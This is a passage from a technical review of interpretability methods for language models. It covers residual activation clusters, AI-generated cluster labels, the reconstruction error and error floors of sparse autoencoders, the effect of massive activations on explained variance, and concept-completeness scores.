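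The share of unmatched clusters also varies widely between models. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) divided late-layer activations from three models of program code into 350 clusters each and compared them with syntactic categories from a code parser. At the 90% threshold, 328 clusters matched in CodeBERT, 274 in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 96 in UniXcoder. Many of UniXcoder's unmatched clusters could still be explained by function, because when a language model labelled the clusters that way, the same 25 labels accounted for the vast majority in all three models. A high match rate also doesn't show that the clusters cover all of the parser's categories, since CodeBERT's 328 matches involved only half of them.

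### What a residual cluster may be

Some residual clusters reflect how researchers prepared the text. If they cut it into passages, the first word of each passage has no context before it, which may make the activations of unrelated words similar. Sharma and colleagues also found that very frequent tokens, such as "int" and ";", tended to dominate clusters and produce large, uninformative groups. Researchers can check for these artefacts by moving the same words to other positions, or capping the number of occurrences per word, and seeing whether the cluster still forms. Position can also be a real concept. In 35 of the BERT clusters, at least 90% of the tokens were the first word of a sentence, which is a feature of the language rather than of how researchers divided the text.

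A cluster may also contain several concepts that would each be easy to name separately. Re-clustering at a finer granularity should then separate them. Ward's method doesn't require a new run for this, because undoing the merger that formed the cluster gives its two parts. Sharma and colleagues describe clusters that blend control flow, error handling and the use of identifiers, and suggest that they capture higher-order abstractions. A finer clustering would help to check whether every member of such a cluster combines these properties, or whether the cluster is a mixture in which some members concern control flow and others error handling.

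The reverse problem is a cluster that holds only a fragment of a concept, so that nothing obvious separates it from its neighbours. We can test for this by looking at coarser clusters. Dalvi and colleagues asked annotators whether each cluster could merge with its nearest relative in the tree to form a meaningful group, as clusters of British and American rock bands would. They said yes for 142 of 187 clusters (75.9%), but that total doesn't show how many of the 36 residual clusters would become meaningful if merged. The test can also easily be too lenient, since almost any two clusters of nouns can merge into "nouns".

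Sometimes annotators can't explain a cluster because they lack the concept. Dalvi and colleagues allow that BERT may learn relations that people can't comprehend. More ordinarily, the annotators may not know the subject, or they may be studying the words in the cluster when the common property is in the text that follows them. One test is to train a simple classifier to predict membership from the text alone, using neighbouring words, punctuation and position, and then try it on new text. If it succeeds, there is a regularity to find, and the clues it relies on may suggest a description. Failure doesn't rule out a regularity, because the rule may be too complicated for the classifier.

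Intervening on the model can provide another clue. If $\mu_A$ is the centre of the residual cluster and $\mu_B$ is the centre of the cluster that an activation $x$ belongs to, researchers can replace $x$ with

$$x' = x + (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

and see how the model's predictions change. This keeps whatever else distinguishes $x$ from its cluster's centre. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing such edits with others of the same size and measuring unintended effects. They also point out that an edit can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The absence of an effect isn't conclusive either, because another pathway may carry the same information.

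Finally, the cluster may be an accident of the sample or of the algorithm's random start. Forced methods are especially prone to this because they have to put every token somewhere. UMAP and k-means both involve random choices, so a second seed is a useful test for them. Ward's method gives the same result every time on the same data, so it needs a new sample or corpus. To compare two runs, one can assign the same tokens to the clusters from each and compute the Jaccard overlap of a cluster $A$ with its closest counterpart $A'$:

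$$J(A, A') = \frac{|A \cap A'|}{|A \cup A'|}$$

Sharma and colleagues used this measure to test whether clusters survived code changes that didn't affect what the program did. The average overlap was about 0.68 after they renamed identifiers and 0.53 after they shuffled the order of statements. No particular value marks a cluster as real, so it is best to compare an unexplained cluster's overlap with that of explained clusters from the same runs. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence doesn't validate a feature's meaning. An artefact of position will also recur as long as researchers split the text in the same way.

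### How the treatment changes the result

Researchers discard residual clusters, merge them, label them "unclear", name them anyway or report them separately. This choice can affect how complete a list looks even when the clusters are the same. The table shows the result of each treatment for the 279 BERT clusters. The second row assumes that half of the 36 residual clusters can merge into explained neighbours.

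| Treatment | Entries on the list | Share of entries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 243 | 100% |
| Merge half into explained neighbours | 261 | 93.1% |
| Label "unclear" | 279 | 87.1% |
| Name anyway | 279 | 100% |
| Report separately | 243, plus 36 open cases | 87.1% of all clusters |

Discarding the unexplained clusters and naming them both give 100%, but they cause different errors. Discarding may remove real concepts. It should also lower coverage, by about 13% of its value if these clusters are of average size, but the drop will appear only if someone recalculates coverage. Naming leaves coverage unchanged but adds 36 entries that may be false.

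Before labelling, Sharma and colleagues discarded tokens with a frequency above 15,000 and clusters with more than 15,000 tokens. The largest clusters are probably among the hardest to explain, so discarding them may have improved the results. They also condensed 1,724 raw labels into 43 standard ones, which makes it easier to find a label that fits. 21 clusters still had the label "Unclear Behavioral Role".

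Reporting unexplained clusters separately, as Dalvi and colleagues did for BERT, is the most informative option. The report is more useful if it also gives the share of activations in these clusters and the tests researchers have tried on them, so readers can distinguish clusters nobody has examined closely from those that five descriptions have failed to explain.

### When a language model supplies the names

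Clustering every layer of a large model produces far more clusters than people can label by hand, so researchers often have another language model do it. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, tried this with ChatGPT on the BERT clusters. Human judges found 90.7% of its labels acceptable, although about a quarter of those were imprecise. In this comparison, people had called 9.7% of the clusters uninterpretable and ChatGPT only 3.3%. (The human figure differs from the earlier 12.9%, so the comparison evidently didn't use exactly the same set of clusters or labels.)

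ChatGPT may have recognized some concepts that the annotators missed. But the prompt did not explicitly allow it to decline, and Mousi and colleagues include an example in which it gave a cluster a false label based on meaning. The drop from 9.7% to 3.3% could come from better explanations, invented ones or both.

Specht and colleagues had Mistral-Small-24B name their clusters. For each cluster, they gave it up to 20 of the most frequent tokens, four example contexts and ten predicted next tokens, and asked for a label of two to six words for what the tokens had in common. The prompt didn't offer "no common property" as an option, and for clusters of blank or boundary tokens, it ruled out labelling them merely as an unknown concept. Every cluster was therefore bound to get a name, whether or not its tokens had a common property.

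The cluster names include "Common English words", despite an instruction to avoid generic labels, and "Function words and metals", which looks like a name for two concepts in one cluster. Specht and colleagues call the names hypotheses for inspection and don't use them to compare models, so a bad name doesn't affect their main results. A bad name would matter if someone counted the named clusters as known concepts.

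The separate prompt that sorted clusters into syntactic and semantic ones did allow the answer "unclear". Semantic and syntactic clusters together made up 91% of the total in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 93% in Qwen3-8B, and essentially all the rest were mixed. Unless these percentages exclude unclear clusters, there can have been at most about 23 of them in Llama and 17 in Qwen, allowing for rounding, out of roughly 10,000 clusters in each model.

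That is far below the 12.9% in the BERT study. HDBSCAN leaves many activations unassigned, so its clusters may well be easier to interpret than those from Ward's method. But classifying a cluster as "semantic" is also much easier than stating what its members share. A list of unrelated nouns could pass as semantic, and a list of unrelated word endings could pass as syntactic.

Even a true explanation can be too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 SAE latents from two models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 distinct labels and had given 101 latents the label "plural nouns". On average, knowing a latent's label still left as much uncertainty about which latent it was as a choice among about seven. The most common labels mostly concern grammatical number, so this collection probably has more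 repetition than a random sample of latents would. Some repeated labels may be correct, because a model can represent the same concept at several layers. Still, counting latents gives a much higher estimate of how many concepts the collection contains than counting labels does.

The usual way to score an explanation doesn't detect this problem. A judge, typically a language model, reads the explanation and predicts which texts will activate the latent. "Plural nouns" can score well for many different latents, especially if the texts that don't activate them contain few plural nouns. McCann also cites Ma and colleagues, who found that such scores favour recall and so tend to penalise overly broad explanations too little.

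McCann's proposed remedy is to compare each latent $f$ with the $k$ latents most similar to it. For each such neighbour $g$, the judge $J$ sees a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g$ but not $f$. The score for the explanation $E$ is

$$S_{\mathrm{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\right]$$

An explanation that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. McCann hasn't yet tried the method with a language model as judge, and estimates that using eight neighbours with four pairs each would take about 32 times the resources of a single ordinary score. The method would be simple to adapt to clusters, using members of the nearest other clusters as counterexamples.

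Tests like this are rare in the studies of clusters. Sharma and colleagues report that 95.8% of GPT-4o's labels were acceptable after they improved the prompt, but only one expert judged the finished labels. Without context, the model had called "<" an opening bracket in places where it marked a constraint on a type. Under Lamsiyah and colleagues' criteria for SAE latents, a label that fits selected examples is weak evidence. Stronger evidence requires predictions on new cases, including counterexamples that closely resemble the real ones. The 87.1%, 90.7% and 95.8% figures all come from people's judgements of clusters or labels, not from such predictions, so they are a better measure of how many clusters seem explicable than of how many have a correct explanation.

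### A triage procedure, worked on one cluster

The tests above vary a great deal in cost, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones. Suppose HDBSCAN has clustered 100,000 activations from a next-token model, and one cluster has 240 members. Its words include "1987", "Leeds", "km", "below" and "MP". The annotators see only these words and the text before them, and find nothing in common. A language model suggests "common news terms". (The cluster and its figures are invented.)

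1. **Check the surface properties.** The members occur at all positions in their passages, and no word accounts for more than 5% of them, so position and frequency are unlikely explanations. However, 171 of the 240 are inside brackets, compared with 2% of all tokens in the sample.

2. **Change the granularity.** A smaller minimum cluster size splits the cluster into groups of 168 and 72. All 168 members of the first group are inside brackets, but only three of the second group are. A coarser clustering merges the original cluster with words that come before commas, which only makes it harder to describe. The finer split is therefore the one to keep.

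3. **Repeat with new text and a new seed.** The group of 168 has a counterpart in the second run with an overlap of 0.66, about the same as the explained clusters. The best overlap for the group of 72 is 0.04. Those 72 activations go back to being unassigned, with a note that the group did not recur. They may be an accident, or they may belong to a concept too rare to form a stable cluster.

4. **Test a description on held-out text.** The first attempt is "words inside brackets". With 50 new members of the cluster and 50 random other tokens, a judge using this description gets 99 out of 100 right. But when the other tokens are also inside brackets, the description fits everything and the score drops to 50. A narrower description, "the last word before a closing bracket", scores 91 on another fresh set. Each new attempt needs fresh tokens, and the threshold for success has to take account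 of the number of attempts. If researchers tested one worthless description for each of 130 residual clusters and accepted anything with a 5% probability of arising by chance, they would accept six or seven of them.

5. **Intervene on the model.** Take activations from words in the middle of a bracket and shift them by the difference between their own average and the centre of the group of 168. The average probability of a closing bracket as the next token rises from 5% to 38%. A random shift of the same length raises it only to 6%. This supports the description, and it explains why the annotators were stuck, since the common property was in the coming output and not in the words they were looking at.

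This adds one concept to the list and lowers coverage by 0.07 percentage points, because 72 activations are no longer in a cluster. If the group had failed step 4 with every description but still recurred and affected the output, it should have stayed on the list as an unexplained concept. A cluster like that is much better evidence of a gap in the list than one that disappears in the next sample.

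## Measuring what a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained

Clustering methods often leave visible signs of what they miss, such as unassigned activations or clusters nobody can explain. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs every activation, so whatever its dictionary lacks goes into the reconstruction error. That error is a single vector per token, and we can't tell from it how much comes from missing concepts, from noise, or from poor estimates of concepts the SAE already has.

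### Explained variance and its complement

The complement of explained variance is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that returned the average activation for every token would have an FVU of 1, and one that reconstructed every activation exactly would have an FVU of 0.

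Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how FVU changes with the size of the dictionary and the number of active latents. They used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, and a type of SAE called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. These are the medians over ten training runs:

| Dictionary size | Active latents ($k$) | Explained variance | FVU |
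|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 64 | 99.20% | 0.80% |
| 3,072 | 64 | 99.32% | 0.68% |
| 6,144 | 64 | 99.41% | 0.59% |
| 3,072 | 32 | 99.17% | 0.83% |
| 3,072 | 128 | 99.49% | 0.51% |

Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 latents reduced the error by 12%, and doubling the number of active latents reduced it by 24%. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dictionary size and the number of active latents.

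The FVU can also fall without the SAE finding more concepts. If the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions, even generic directions can rebuild almost any activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild everything perfectly with one active latent per token. It would have an entry for every possible activation, which would reveal nothing about the model's concepts. A milder version of this occurs in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its larger dictionaries had lower error at the same sparsity, but some of their latents seemed to be specialised pieces of a latent in a smaller dictionary.

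Papers also normalize the error differently. Gao and colleagues rescale every activation to length one before they measure the error. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's error by the squared length of that token's activation and trims the extremes before averaging. Researchers often call the unexplained remainder "dark matter", and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that published figures for dark matter measure several different things and are not interchangeable.

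### The error floor

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. They found that the error $L$ depends on the dictionary size $n$ and the number of active latents $k$ roughly as follows (with their coefficients rounded):

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. With 64 active latents ($k = 64$), each doubling of $n$ removes about 12% of it. The second term doesn't depend on $n$, so it sets a floor on the error, which is 0.19 at this $k$. For a dictionary of 16 million latents, the formula gives a total error of 0.26, more than two thirds of which is the floor. A dictionary a thousand times larger would still have an error of 0.21.

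Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since a large enough autoencoder can rebuild its input perfectly, but the formula fitted their data much worse without the constant. They tentatively suggest that some components of the activations have less structure than others and that an SAE learns these more slowly, with pure noise as the extreme case. To measure how slowly an SAE learns noise, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 activations of the same dimension. Halving the error therefore takes about 33 million times as many latents for noise, compared with about 14 times as many for GPT-2. An error that falls as slowly as it does for noise looks constant over any range of sizes that someone could actually train, so a good fit with a floor doesn't prove that the error would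 never reach zero.

The height of the floor is also uncertain. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues plot error against training compute, and the constant in that curve is only 0.09. The formula above gives a floor that low only if $k$ is in the hundreds of thousands, far outside the range where the formula holds.

A floor in the FVU could have different implications for a list of concepts depending on its cause, and the FVU would be the same in each of the following three cases. If the unexplained variance is noise that the model ignores, a dictionary could contain every concept and still have an FVU of 20%. If it comes from concepts that don't take the form of a few active directions, a larger dictionary of the same kind would never complete the list. If the FVU is actually still falling very slowly because of a long tail of rare concepts, a larger dictionary would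 eventually complete the list, but it would have to be impractically large.

Zaher and colleagues looked for the floor in newer data. They fitted scaling laws to 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had only two dictionary sizes at comparable settings, too few to tell whether the curve levels off or keeps falling, so they could estimate a floor at only six layers. Among those six, the floor was higher where the activations lay on more strongly curved surfaces and varied in more directions.

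Real activations that are more curved also tend to have more dimensions, so Zaher and colleagues used 150 synthetic data sets to separate the two effects. The number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest size they trained, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat data almost without error. Curvature leaves error because a sum of a few directions is flat, and a flat approximation gets farther from a curved surface as one moves along it.

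This need not create a true floor. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time for it. With 8 evenly spaced directions for the circle, the SAE leaves 5% of the variance unexplained. With 16 it leaves 1.3%, and with 80 it leaves 0.05%, though the single concept then takes up 80 entries in the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues more generally that approximating a curved feature more closely can require more latents, but that curvature alone doesn't prove that some error must remain. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether their floor would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

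### Splitting the error into parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the error has any structure of its own. They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations, of which they used 150,000 to fit linear regressions and the other 97,000 to test them.

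Writing $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the reconstruction error, they tried to predict both its size and the vector itself from the original activation:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x, \qquad e \approx Bx$$

The regressions fit the vector $a$ and the matrix $B$, along with a constant. The measure of success is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that each regression predicts.

The toy model with ten concepts, whose dictionary lacks only the two rare ones, shows what to expect if missing concepts were the only problem. The error on each token is the part of the activation along the two missing directions. Since all ten directions are at right angles, a matrix $B$ that keeps those two directions and deletes everything else predicts the error exactly. The squared size of the error is the number of rare concepts present, which is also a linear function of the activation, so both regressions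 would have an $R^2$ of 100%.

In the real models, the $R^2$ for the size of the error was between 70% and 95%. This range evidently excludes the first few layers, where Engels and colleagues report low values, and the last few, where they report a steep drop. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse, except in the earliest layers, where token identity did better. The $R^2$ for the error vector ranged from 15% to 72%. It was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active latents, as one would expect if these had fewer concepts left to find.

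Shrinkage, where an SAE makes its reconstructions too short, is a less interesting source of predictable error, and it explains only part of the result. If an SAE made every reconstruction 10% too short, the error would be one tenth of the activation, and a linear regression would predict it perfectly. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% too short. But if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

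Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. They divide the linear error into "absent features", which a larger dictionary would learn, and linear error that would remain at any size. To do this, they fit a curve to the FVU of SAEs of increasing size and find where the curve levels off.

In a hypothetical example, an SAE has an FVU of 30%. Adding the linear prediction $Bx$ to its reconstruction lowers this to 15%, so the nonlinear error is 15% of the variance and the linear error is the other 15%. As SAEs grow, their FVU seems to approach 22%. Growing the dictionary would then remove 8 points of the linear error, which count as absent features, and leave the other 7.

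Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sparse sum of directions plus a dense component that no small set of directions can capture. The linear error would then consist mostly of missing concepts and the dense component, while the nonlinear error would come mostly from the SAE getting the strength or direction of a concept slightly wrong. They tested this on artificial activations made from an SAE's reconstructions, where they could remove latents and add noise in known amounts. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to its output. The method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions instead, so it depends on real activations having the same kind of structure as SAE reconstructions, which is plausible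 but hard to check.

### Testing the split

If the two kinds of error differ, it should be harder to find concepts in the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues took the error from one SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear part left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left about 59%. A language model then wrote explanations of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used them to predict when the latents would be active. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for the linear part. The size of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear error.

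All of these differences are in the same direction, but those between the new SAEs are small. The SAE for the nonlinear part still explained about 41% of that part's variance, and its latents were only slightly harder to interpret. It seems safer to say that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing concepts than to say it contains none.

The nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, which makes the predictions worse, and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. If the nonlinear error were noise irrelevant to the predictions, adding it back shouldn't have helped.

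They tried two ways of reducing the nonlinear error. One was to keep the dictionary but replace the SAE's encoder with a search that chooses the active latents more carefully for each activation. This lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. That is some evidence against the idea that the nonlinear part comes from the SAE's mistakes, although the search may only be good at fixing simple mistakes, such as shrinkage.

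The other approach relied on the fact that an activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation, the attention output and the feed-forward network's output. Engels and colleagues used the SAE reconstruction of each of these to predict the error. These reconstructions predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and 6–10% of the total error. The reconstruction of layer 20's own activation predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but that figure is misleading because the error is calculated partly from that reconstruction.

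### What rests on extrapolation

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error can be measured directly for each SAE. Dividing the linear error into absent features and a permanent remainder requires estimating where a curve would level off at dictionary sizes nobody has trained. It also assumes that the nonlinear error stays constant as the dictionary grows. Engels and colleagues saw this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, across dictionary sizes that varied more than tenfold. In the four other layers where they compared sizes, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with larger dictionaries, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. Any estimate of how much of the error comes from concepts not yet found is therefore a forecast, based mainly on evidence from two layers.

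*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the measurement with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of it was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that the linear error contains concepts that the general SAEs had no room for, since a dictionary that uses all its latents for medicine can include more medical concepts. But the experiment again used Gemma 2 9B, and the study by Zaher and colleagues also used Gemma 2, so neither shows whether the same share of the error is linearly predictable in newer models.

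### Why larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found that the tokens with large errors in a smaller SAE mostly remained difficult for a larger one, although the errors were smaller. They multiplied the smaller SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant to predict the larger SAE's error on the same token. The predictions were good for every pair, but they got worse as the difference in size increased.

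Their explanation is that much of the error on each token doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a small SAE has an error of 14 on one token, with 4 from missing concepts, and an error of 3 on another, with 1 from missing concepts. If a larger SAE halves the part from missing concepts and leaves the rest unchanged, the errors become 12 and 2.5, so the first token still has a far larger error. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed mostly the same.

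If this is right, the nonlinear error of a small SAE should help predict the total error of a larger one. It did help, but it explained at most 5% of the variation that the simpler prediction had missed. Other factors may make a token hard to reconstruct at every SAE size. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage have higher error, and suggest that these tokens' activations contain more features.

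The average FVU can therefore fall while concepts that occur mainly on difficult tokens stay poorly represented. The improvement could come mostly from tokens that the smaller SAE already reconstructed fairly well, or from a small reduction in error on all tokens. Reporting the error for each token, or at least for the worst 10% of tokens, would show whether this is happening.

### When one direction dominates the variance

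The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, with up to 34 million latents, explained at least 65% of the variance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with only 14,336 latents on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and these explained 99.96%. The smaller dictionaries scored higher because of the properties of Qwen's activations, not because they are more complete.

Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions of the activation vector on a few tokens, often the first one in a passage. Models use attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and massive activations let attention go to these few tokens when there is nothing useful to draw on. Gao and colleagues found that the first token's activation vector in GPT-2 was more than ten times as long as the others in most layers, and very easy to reconstruct.

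Because variance depends on squared distances, a few such tokens can account for nearly all of it. Most of the variance then lies along a single direction, the first principal component, which is the direction in which the activations vary most. Let $w_1$ be its share of the variance. Errors along this component and errors in all other directions are at right angles, so they add up:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

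In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component holds 99.888% of the variance, and the SAEs rebuild it almost exactly. All the other directions hold the remaining 0.112%. The SAEs fail to explain 33% of this remainder, but that is only 0.037% of the total variance, so the explained variance is 99.96%. A dictionary that captured only the first component would score 99.89%.

The next table gives Delisle and Tan's results for five models. The last column shows the effect of their correction, which is to train the SAE without the first component.

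| Model | Variance on first component | Explained variance | Unexplained in the rest | Unexplained in the rest, corrected SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Qwen SAEs have the highest explained variance of the five and those for Gemma-2-9B have the lowest, but the Qwen SAEs are the worst when the first component is excluded. The GPT-2 dictionaries whose explained variance was above 99% at every setting still leave between 11% and 18% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

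How much this affects published SAEs depends on how researchers prepared the activations. For several public collections, Delisle and Tan divided the FVU outside the first component by the total FVU. The typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, so their total FVU was accurate. The problem is therefore unlikely to explain the results of Engels and colleagues, who used the first two collections and also dropped the early tokens. The ratio was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope SAEs were not meant for massive activations, which their developers had filtered out before training. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms from their test data, the ratio fell to about 1.03.

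Dropping the first token is a simpler remedy, but it doesn't always work. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduces the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7%, because massive activations also occur on other tokens.

### Training without the dominant direction

The corrected measure, $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$, needs no new training. Anyone with a sample of activations and their reconstructions can find the first principal component, remove it from both, and calculate the FVU again. Delisle and Tan also propose a change to the SAE itself, which they call bypass. They find the first component $v_1$ from the training activations and subtract it from each activation:

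$$x' = (x - \bar{x}) - \big(v_1 \cdot (x - \bar{x})\big)\,v_1$$

The SAE learns to reconstruct $x'$. The first component and the average activation are added back to the reconstruction before it returns to the language model, so the model keeps the signal it uses for attention.

Bypass reduced the unexplained share of the rest by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the eight other models compared in this way. The reconstructions also harmed the models' predictions less, and the latents that most influenced those predictions became much more consistent between training runs.

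The gain for Qwen is so large because its ordinary SAE wastes much of its capacity. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of its 64 active latents help rebuild the first component, which takes only one number to describe. The same is true in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but such tokens are rare. On ordinary tokens, the SAEs for those two models use only one to three latents this way, while the Qwen SAE uses about 27.

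Bypass has a small advantage in these comparisons because it uses the first component in addition to its 64 latents. Delisle and Tan repeated the training with 63 latents in four of the models to make the totals equal. Qwen kept 99% of its improvement, and the other three kept between 68% and 80%. They also compared bypass with whitening, which rescales the activations so that variance is more similar across directions. On Qwen, whitening reduced the error outside the first component by 39%, slightly more than the 38% for bypass, but it increased the total error to 2.4 times that of the ordinary SAE.

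Even with bypass, the SAEs leave between 11% and 28% of the variance outside the first component unexplained, depending on the model. The dictionaries are small, so larger ones would probably leave less unexplained. The corrected figure still weights each direction by its variance, so a large second component could hide errors in the same way as the first.

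## Testing whether the unexplained part affects the model's output

The length of a reconstruction error doesn't determine what it does to the model's output, because later layers respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others. One way to measure the effect is the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities $P$ and the probabilities $Q$ it produces from the reconstruction:

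$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The sum is over all possible next tokens $t$ and is zero if the two distributions are the same. For a small error $e$, it is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}e^\top F e$, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. Suppose the sensitivity is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another. An error of length 0.1 in the first direction gives a divergence of 0.5. This is 100 times the divergence of 0.005 from an error of length 1 in the second direction, even though the first error has only 1% of the squared length.

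End-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the KL divergence instead of the squared error, can make large errors that have little effect on the model's output. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) scaled the errors of such SAEs to different lengths. The divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50, while the average distance between two real activations was 82. But changing an activation along one of these SAEs' latent directions affected the output no more than it did with ordinary SAEs. An SAE can therefore preserve the output well without finding directions that matter more to the model.

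The size of the error better predicts the effect on the model's output when the SAEs being compared are similar. Gao and colleagues varied the dictionary size while keeping the number of active latents fixed, and found that the KL divergence followed a power law in the squared error. The relationship differs between designs, and their TopK SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than older designs with the same error.

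### Predicting the answer from concept scores

Yeh and colleagues measure how much of a classifier's accuracy survives when only the concept scores are available. Each score is the dot product of an activation with a concept's direction, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. A function $g$ turns the scores $v(x)$ back into an activation, and the remaining layers $h$ of the original model make a prediction from it. With $f$ for the full model, $y$ for the correct label and $a_r$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

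$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr[h(g(v(x)))\ \text{predicts}\ y] - a_r}{\Pr[f(x)\ \text{predicts}\ y] - a_r}$$

If the full model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and the best $g$ gives 74% accuracy, the score is $(0.74 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.8$. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small neural network as $g$, so a low score can also mean that this network failed to use the information in the concepts.

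The formula compares predictions with the correct label, not with the model's own answer. In the example, the two sets of predictions could agree on as few as 64% of inputs, if the concept-based version is correct on every input the full model gets wrong. So a list of concepts could score high and still explain the model's mistakes poorly.

Yeh and colleagues also propose a method that searches for directions with a high completeness score, while keeping each direction close to a group of real examples and different from the others. They tested it on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which determined the correct labels. People looked at the image patches closest to each of the five discovered concepts and named the shape the patches shared. They identified all five relevant shapes with this method, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis,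 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE. The other ten shapes don't affect the labels, so a list of concepts can have a perfect completeness score without them, even if the network represents them.

A second experiment used photographs of 50 kinds of animals. The method produced 53 concepts after near-duplicates were removed, and it had the highest score of the methods compared. The third experiment used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts were enough for a score of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89% if guessing gives 50%. Two of the four mostly concerned negative phrases and two mostly positive ones. Adding phrases from the most negative concept to the ends of reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, and adding phrases from the most positive one raised it to 0.678. These four concepts are nearly sufficient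 for deciding whether a review is positive or negative, but they would be of little use to a language model, which has to choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

To divide the score among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues average how much each one adds when it joins every possible subset of the others. In the exclusive-or model with ten concepts, any nine have a score of 0 and all ten have a score of 1, so each concept gets a tenth. (The shares should add up to the total score. In the film experiment the published shares add up to 0.90, not 0.97, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

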